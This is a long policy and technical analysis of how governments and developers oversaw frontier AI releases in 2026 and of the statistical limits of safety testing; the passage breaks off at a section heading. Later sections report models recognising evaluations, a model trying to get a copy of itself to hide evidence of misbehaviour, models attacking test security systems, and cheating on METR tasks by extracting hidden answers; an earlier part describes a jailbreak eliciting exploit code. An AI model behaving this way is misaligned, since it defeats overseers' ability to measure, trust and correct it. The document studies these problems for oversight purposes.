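The release is profitable for the developer, but its risks to society outweigh its benefits. Better tests would not change the developer's decision, since it already knows the risk. A law requiring it to pay for the damage would not change the decision either, because the developer would run out of money after covering a tenth of it.

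Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally also supports having an outside body approve releases. If one body held every developer to the same tests, a company that failed them would not lose customers to a rival with equally bad results. This works only for companies under the body's authority. That authority may not extend to foreign developers, and it cannot cover models that people have already downloaded.

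Supporters often point to other industries. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* contrasts AI with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests before publishing the data and setting national standards. AI companies, by contrast, can limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them. But American carmakers certify their own cars, and the agency steps in later if it finds a defect, so the comparison supports common standards and recalls more than approval in advance. Aircraft are a better precedent because a new type of airliner needs a Federal Aviation Administration certificate before it can carry passengers.

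Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory tests and a legal power to block dangerous deployments in an essay of 10 June. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*, the tests would apply to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, or to companies with over 500 million dollars in AI revenue or 1 billion dollars in AI research spending. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect its own lead. The thresholds partly weaken that charge, since most of the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

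Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to do the testing, and wants evaluators inside each company with access similar to employees'. He would also block the training and release of any model that reached certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

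### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, and the delay led to changes in the text. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with the May draft. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order gave it up to 30. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

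The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. A model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

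A participating developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no period between this first, limited release and a public one.

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so an official who disliked a test result could not use the order to refuse a release. But the order does not change departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

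### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small group of security partners. The company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relies on reporting by The Information, adds that officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced the planned release.

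On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter applying export controls to both models. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

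The government cited national security as its reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

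Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, down to the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, suspending Fable 5 did not remove access to any ability shown in the report. This is good evidence about the flaws Amazon found, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. It is weaker evidence about what the same prompts might have got Fable 5 to do on harder targets, which may have been the government's real worry. Anthropic called the technique narrow and judged that it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

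The restriction fit the reported problem poorly. A ban on foreign nationals would have left an American criminal free to use the jailbreak while shutting out a Canadian hospital. It protected against the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not apply it selectively and had to shut down the models completely. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, regardless of the user's nationality, but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work.

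The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations that the government had approved. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision.

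Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and supply staff and computing power for joint research. The company did not say whether officials had required any of this before lifting the controls. According to its post, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, found the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they did, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a suspension, but the government has not published the reasoning that could explain this.

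Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. It advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. A developer that could check nationality could obey a similar order without cutting off its other users.

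### The first customers for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back the public launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced on 26 June that only a small group of vetted partners would get the model at first, and that it had shared their details with the authorities. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman had told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

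The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Even after OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies agreed. It seems that no single official's approval would have been enough.

The reason for the restriction was the model's strength at cyberattacks. An unnamed source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability and that the administration wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. The arrangement amounted to a conditional approval, since OpenAI could deploy the model only to named customers until the government was satisfied.

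The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Nair (2026) repeats a single-source Axios report that the Commerce Department had approved a broad release after further government testing. Neither the department nor the White House had commented. OpenAI did not name its partners, and outsiders did not learn what the extra tests measured or what result would have blocked the public launch.

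The June order provided for something like this by inviting developers to choose trusted partners with the government, but the agencies had not yet finished the framework for doing so. On this account, the government also went beyond choosing early partners and decided when everyone else could have the model. OpenAI had complied with a request, although no published order required it to. But after what had happened to Fable 5, a developer could reasonably doubt that refusing was safe.

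### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework is not classified, but the White House did not publish it. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed when companies would start using it.

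Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials fear most. The procedure does not need to be secret. Officials could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision, what a developer may do if it disagrees and when the government will give its reasons, without revealing any test questions.

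OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read a draft of the White House's AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published. A company that has read the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a smaller rival has to guess what they require.

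The White House had still not released the document by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra was reviewed because Altman mentioned it in an interview. He called the review "productive" but did not say whether it had changed anything.

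In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the design because the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the models. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would be judging. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for federal use after an outside assessment. The paper also recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can currently tell whether a hospital or a power company would qualify.

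The government's testing unit has lost some of its independence. The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the unit's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the heads of the same two offices that had negotiated with OpenAI. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, Associated Press reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

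### Who may examine a model and who may stop it

"Outside approval" can refer to several different powers. A reviewer studies the evidence and gives an opinion, and an auditor checks whether a company has met a standard. Neither can necessarily prevent a release, which requires the legal power to forbid it. A full approval system goes further, because the developer needs permission before release even if no one has objected.

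In the European Union, the developer makes the first decision about release, and the European Commission has the power to intervene. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that such models could cause across the Union. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. A developer that signs it defines in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, judges whether its model stays within that limit, and goes ahead only if it does. The developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model but does not need the office's permission to release the model.

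The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act provides for these powers from 2 August 2026. This arrangement resembles the American suspension of Fable 5 more than a licence, because the authority acts on a model that may already be on sale. Unlike its American counterpart, a European developer can read beforehand which body may act, what it may demand and how large the fine can be.

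Illinois relies on independent audits. The White House adopted a voluntary version on 29 September, when six companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes one page of commitments, including internal controls on dangerous abilities, a team to check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

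If a company reaches those dates in the wrong order, its auditor will start work before it has a minimum standard to audit against. A month's gap is harmless if the auditor spends it helping to find weaknesses. The larger problem is that each company hires its own auditor and writes its own controls, so two companies could get equally good reports while providing very different levels of protection.

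| Arrangement | Who decides on release | Who examines the model | Who can stop or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | The developer | Federal agencies, if the developer takes part | Nobody under the order itself |
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | The developer | No published procedure | The Commerce Department, for foreign nationals' access |
| EU law and code of practice | The developer, by its own stated criteria | The developer, then the Commission if it chooses | The Commission |
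| White House accord | The developer | An external auditor whom the developer hires | Nobody outside the company |
| Amodei's proposal | The developer, unless the government blocks it | Government agencies or licensed testers | The government |

Even Amodei's plan, the most demanding in the table, would give the government a veto without necessarily making every developer wait for permission. In practice, the difference between a veto and required approval may depend on when testing happens. If tests must finish before a release and the government can block it based on the results, a developer will wait for those results under either system.

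### Objections to the American process

Most of the criticism in 2026 came from people who accept that governments should have some say. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he did not like the government picking the customers. TechCentral reported that OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step and warned that this level of government access should not become permanent, because it would keep good tools from developers, security professionals and partners abroad. These objections concern one condition and how long it lasts, and a process with a published deadline and criteria would meet most of them.

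Choosing customers individually is also slow and easy to abuse. An official who must approve each firm has to learn about each one, and can grant or withhold approval as a favour. If the government published the criteria instead, a developer could apply them itself and the government could check a sample of its decisions. For most purposes that seems clearly better, though officials may have secret information about a particular firm that could not be written into a published rule.

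In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the White House was making opaque, political decisions case by case, without the formal procedures it should have spent years preparing. He expected Anthropic to face more suspicion than OpenAI, and he worried that officials would use approvals as leverage in other matters. He was still glad that the government had started to act. The treatment of GPT-5.6 also made him less inclined to think that the action against Fable 5 was simply an attack on Anthropic.

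There were grounds for that suspicion. Before the suspension, the government had classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. This does not show that the Commerce Department acted for political reasons, but when a department gives no details, people have little besides past disputes with the company to help them judge whether it acted fairly.

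The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. This objection to secrecy would be even stronger if the government gained a formal power to refuse releases. In June, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) also pointed out that the government had shown it could stop a model, but not who should decide to do so, what evidence should trigger the decision or how the public could tell whether it was justified.

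Anthropic objected to the standard of evidence. The company supports a power to block releases, under a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, then, as the company argues, a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly every new model. A government could still reasonably recall a model over a serious jailbreak, so somebody has to distinguish the serious ones from the rest.

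To help with this, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

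By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things, and low on the second. Under such a scale, the Commerce Department would have had to either accept those scores or explain what Anthropic had missed.

The proposal had no published rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose one jailbreak scores 10, 10, 2 and 2 out of 10, because it unlocks almost everything but takes great skill to find and use, while another scores 6 on all four criteria. Both average 6, but the first is far more dangerous if a foreign intelligence service uses it, because the service has the skill, and the second is probably worse if the concern is common criminals. A government worried about rival states would need to give more weight to the first two criteria.

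The first criterion has the same weakness as DeepSeek's levels, because a jailbreak's score will fall as other companies release stronger models. Most of the companies drafting the scale also make products that it would be used to judge, so a government should be slow to adopt their cut-off for action, even if it finds their four headings useful.

### Objections to outside approval in any form

David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This shows that regulation need not ruin an industry, but not that a regulator could keep up with AI, where one company's releases may be only weeks apart.

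Outside reviewers are also biased, but in the opposite direction from the developer. If the chance of catastrophe in the earlier example were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would fall to 1 billion dollars against benefits of 5 billion, so society should want the release. But an official who approves it will be blamed if the catastrophe happens and will get little credit for the benefits, so the official may well refuse. A legal deadline and a duty to publish reasons for a refusal would make refusal less likely. No design removes this bias altogether, because people notice disasters more readily than products that never appeared.

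The harm from delay depends on how long reviews take. Mowshowitz thinks the first few weeks of review would add almost no delay, since other preparations take that long anyway. He accepts an estimate that American developers are about nine months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a two-month review would leave the models Americans can buy about seven months ahead. The lead would not shrink further with each release, because developers would keep training new models during the reviews, but reviews that often lasted several months would remove much of it.

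For the same reason, approval at release does little about the dangers of a model inside the company that made it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told Axios that staff could misuse an unreleased model or it could leak to adversaries. She would have someone assess the most capable models within each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company planned to release them. This is a serious objection to making release the only point of control. An outside body could still have a role, and regular assessments would give it more to do, as would Amodei's evaluators inside the companies.

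A lack of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. The American testing unit receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and it lost two directors in 2026. Anthropic has offered staff and computing power for government tests, which would help, but an agency that relies on a developer's engineers to run its tests loses some of the independence it was created to provide. Research centres or licensed testers could supply the missing expertise, but the government would then have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient tester, for example by assigning testers itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

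## Can test results show that a threshold has not been crossed?

Whether a company or a government makes the final decision, somebody has to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The view that fixed thresholds should settle the decision depends most on this judgment, because a rule requiring safeguards above some level is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model is above it. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform the task. Showing that a model lacks the ability is much harder, because its failures may only mean that the testers used poor methods.

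### What a run of failures proves

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that it fails $n$ independent attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Larch's developer used the 95 per cent upper bound, which is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. For large $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$, so lowering it tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. Getting the bound below 1 per cent takes 299 attempts if the model fails them all, and 473 if it succeeds once.

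The bound applies to a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success in one attempt | Upper bound on at least one success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 39% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5% |

Testers who have watched a model fail 29 times have therefore learned almost nothing about what a patient attacker could do with it.

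Repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent either. Suppose testers give a model ten problems, run 30 attempts at each, and see 300 failures. If a model that cannot solve a problem fails it every time, the testers have made only ten independent observations. The upper bound on the share of such problems the model could solve is then 26 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent failures would give. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards) for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks. The company calculated its confidence intervals by resampling the attempts at each problem, which ignores some of the variation between problems and can make the intervals too narrow. If a model has failed every attempt, every resample also contains only failures,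 so the interval has zero width.

Attackers violate the formula's assumption that trials resemble real use, because they choose the requests most likely to work. They also adapt to the safeguards, so a test result holds only for the version and amount of effort tested, as Srivastava points out. A trick that testers would find once in 10,000 random prompts may work nearly every time for someone who knows it, and that person can publish it.

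A test, like a small first release, will usually miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, but a service with 10 million uses a day will produce about 100 cases daily. Testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to put an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. They can sometimes run that many when software checks the results, but hardly when the trials require human experts in a laboratory.

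### From a score to a threshold

A capability threshold describes something a model could do in the world, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and a test score is only indirect evidence of that. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three ways developers connect test scores to thresholds.

The easiest way to check that a new model has not crossed a threshold is to compare it with an older model that the developer already considers safe. This works well if the new model is clearly weaker, but small improvements can add up unnoticed over several releases. Suppose a test cannot reliably detect a difference of less than 4 points, and each of five releases scores 3 points higher than the one before. Comparing each release with the previous one would show no clear change, even though the fifth is 15 points better than the original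 model.

Developers can also test for a *bottleneck*, an ability that experts believe an attacker would need and that few people have. If the model cannot supply it, the attack should remain infeasible. This is the strongest argument that a threshold has not been crossed, but it depends on the experts having chosen the right bottleneck, and they may not have. An attacker might also combine two models that each supply what the other lacks.

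The most realistic method is to simulate much of an attack, for example by having novices do a harmless version of the laboratory work with and without the model. Such trials are slow and usually small. If 6 of 20 people succeed with the model and 3 of 20 without it, the model appears to have doubled the success rate. But the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse to 40 better, so the model may have given no help or a great deal. For this reason, the Forum advises caution about negative results.

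Developers also have to choose what to compare a score with. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent used an average human score of 40 per cent on a set of 350 virology questions. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published in February 2026, gave a median expert score of 22.1 per cent for what appears to be the same set. A model that scored 30 per cent would have been below the human level in the first card but above it in the second.

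OpenAI's hacking tests show how testing for a necessary skill can support the conclusion that a model has not crossed a threshold. After studying past incidents, the company decided that to cause severe harm, a model must be able to find advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and do both consistently. It chose one benchmark for each of these skills and set warning levels called *canary thresholds*. A model has to pass all three before it could be rated High in cybersecurity, but passing them does not prove that it should be.

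All three tests are easier or narrower than a real attack. One uses set puzzles, another covers only web applications, and the third uses a practice network with no defenders. Failure is therefore informative, because a model that cannot get through an unguarded network is unlikely to get through a guarded one. Every earlier OpenAI model had missed at least one threshold. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High, though it expected models to reach that level soon.

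GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the consistency threshold. In February 2026 its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, became the first model to pass all three thresholds. On the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, the newer model scored 90 per cent and the older one 87. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts in 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's reviewers also considered other evidence, which was necessary because a threshold set between two such scores would separate models that the test can hardly distinguish.

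### When a test underestimates a model

*Weak elicitation* is testing that fails to draw out what a model can do. The most common cause is probably the model's safety training. A model that refuses a dangerous question scores as badly as one that does not know the answer, but an attacker may be able to get past the refusal. Developers therefore often test a version trained to rarely refuse.

OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one biology test, where the experts' consensus score is 80 per cent, GPT-5.2-Thinking gave a refusal or a safe partial answer to 30 per cent of the questions. If a model answered 50 out of 100 questions correctly, got 20 wrong and refused 30, it would score 50 per cent if refusals counted as failures and 80 per cent if they counted as successes.

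Test results also depend on the number of attempts allowed. A model that solves a hacking puzzle one time in ten has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts. The chance of success over 12 attempts is the right measure for an attacker who can practise in private, while the success rate on a single attempt is more informative for an attacker who must avoid detection.

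Changes to a product during testing can also mislead testers. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and calculations. Its scores on two tests fell below those of an older model, o3. Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer product was less capable.

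In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Outsiders will find better techniques after a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin below the threshold or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

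Bayes' rule shows how much weak elicitation costs. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and a model that has not crossed it passes the test as safe 95 per cent of the time. If good testers would catch a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, the chance that a model they pass is dangerous falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 8\%.$$

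If weaker testers would catch it 40 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 21 per cent. The two reports would look identical, so a reader needs to know how hard the testers tried.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, perhaps by hiding an ability or obeying rules it would otherwise break. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of safety tests and always behaves well in those. A run of 299 clean trials then puts an upper bound of about 10 per cent, instead of 1 per cent, on its rate of misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test. If testers do not know how often the model recognises tests, they cannot calculate this bound.

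This worry has some basis. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model whose launch the American government delayed, was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR that in one incident the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The visibility of the misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

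GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, misbehaved much less. OpenAI built traps that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted the attack in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes this to better alignment, and Astra did solve some of the tasks honestly. But a model that had learned to spot the traps could produce the same result. METR thinks distinguishing better alignment from trap detection requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

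### Three scores for one model

Cheating complicated METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem that better elicitation would not have solved. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

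The result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score these attempts. Suppose a developer's release policy required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 100 hours. The last column applies Srivastava's statuses to the claim that the model is below that limit.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Supported |
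| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unresolved |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Refuted, if the estimate is taken at face value |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The highest figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

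How to score a test in which the model cheats depends on the danger being tested. A model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do research, so counting the theft as a success would exaggerate its ability to improve AI. For a cybersecurity threshold, however, breaking into the test environment may itself show the ability being tested. A developer should therefore set a scoring rule for each threshold before the test, because staff who choose one afterwards can pick, perhaps in good faith, the rule that allows the release.

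METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. This judgement seems sensible, but it relies on OpenAI's figures and on progress remaining fairly smooth. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed its post before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

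### Four decisions made in doubt

At least four times between May 2025 and August 2026, a developer applied stronger safeguards because it could not show that a model was below a threshold.

| Model | Evidence | What the developer could not rule out | Safeguards | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on weapons-related tests | Significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training | Classifiers, monitoring, stronger protection of the weights | Open at launch, with tests continuing |
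| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains over models already near the threshold | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | Training to refuse, two-stage monitoring, account bans | Still no definitive evidence for GPT-5 in August |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Passed all three canary thresholds | High ability in cyberattacks | Monitoring, vetted access to advanced functions | OpenAI rated later models High |
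| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Strong internal tests and expert assessments | Critical ability in cyberattacks | Isolated testing, universal monitoring, stronger refusals | Confirmed on 1 September |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that outside testers found Claude Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could still conclude from tests that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. It said it might remove Opus 4's new protections if further tests showed that the model was below that threshold. The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the first classifiers used in the new protections dealt only with biological weapons.

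The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. It answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required literature searches, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven experts spent a few hours with a version that rarely refused requests. They thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but they also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI decided that a series of small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without the safeguards. OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5 the next month, again without definitive evidence.

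OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it could not be certain the model had High ability, but Sam Altman, quoted by Fortune (2026), called it the first model that "hits" High. The safeguards were the same either way, but if staff come to treat an unproven High rating as fact, they may use it as a reference point when they judge the next model.

Astra is the only one of the four models that its developer later said had definitely crossed the threshold. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it had reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion the night before. Over the next 25 days it gathered much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but its training data might have included the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed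 serious flaws in the software that runs code inside a web browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

Human experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer and separately raised an ordinary user's access to full control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the finding when the company released Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted.

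OpenAI could confirm the finding because a working exploit directly demonstrates the dangerous ability. Biological thresholds will probably stay in doubt for longer, because nobody can responsibly ask a novice to build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps. Even for Astra, the final step took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the targets, though impressive, were one browser and one operating system.

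Anthropic handled its threshold for automated AI research differently. In February 2026, it acknowledged that it had become harder and more subjective to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. It had given a similar warning with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had promised then to write a sabotage report for every clearly more capable model. Anthropic thus found that the threshold had not been crossed, but added some of the protection that the opposite finding would have required.

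### When the burden of proof should shift

A developer normally looks for evidence that a model is dangerous before restricting it. When the *burden of proof* shifts, the developer must restrict the model unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. How early this should happen depends on what the restriction costs. Let $q$ be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, $H$ the expected harm that a safeguard would prevent if it has, and $C$ the cost of the safeguard, including the honest work it blocks. The safeguard is worth having if

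$$qH > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold would cause an expected 5 billion dollars of harm. A classifier that prevents this harm and costs 50 million is justified if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Halting the project would also prevent the harm but would cost 1 billion, so it is justified only if the chance is above 20 per cent. In the earlier example, a model that passed a good test still had an 8 per cent chance of being dangerous, and one that passed a weak test had a 21 per cent chance. Both models should get the classifier, but only the second should be halted, and better testing might then allow the project to resume.

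When safeguards are cheap and the potential harm is severe, the burden of proof should therefore shift well before a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's canary thresholds are a reasonable way to do this, because the company sets these warning levels in advance and falling short of just one is fairly strong evidence that a model is safe. The margin should be wider if testers had little time, could not remove the model's refusals, or saw signs that it recognised the tests.

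A developer should also state what evidence would justify lifting the safeguards. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating all its recent models as High in biology. That may well be right, but a developer can keep such a rating in place indefinitely on the basis of doubt alone. This harms biologists, among others, when a classifier blocks their legitimate questions.

Test results can support a decision to leave out extra safeguards if the model clearly fails at something an attacker would need, even after testers have tried hard to draw out that ability. Much less evidence is needed to support adding safeguards. When a model is close to a threshold, more capability tests may not establish before the release date whether it has crossed it. A developer will often learn more by testing whether its safeguards would hold if the model were as dangerous as the developer fears.

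## Who may grant an exception, and within what limits?

When testing cannot settle whether a model is safe enough, somebody will often propose deploying it anyway. A customer may be waiting while a safeguard required by the written rules is unfinished. Whether the model is deployed then depends on who has the authority to waive the rule, and on whether anyone above that person finds out in time to object.

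### How a dispute moves up at OpenAI

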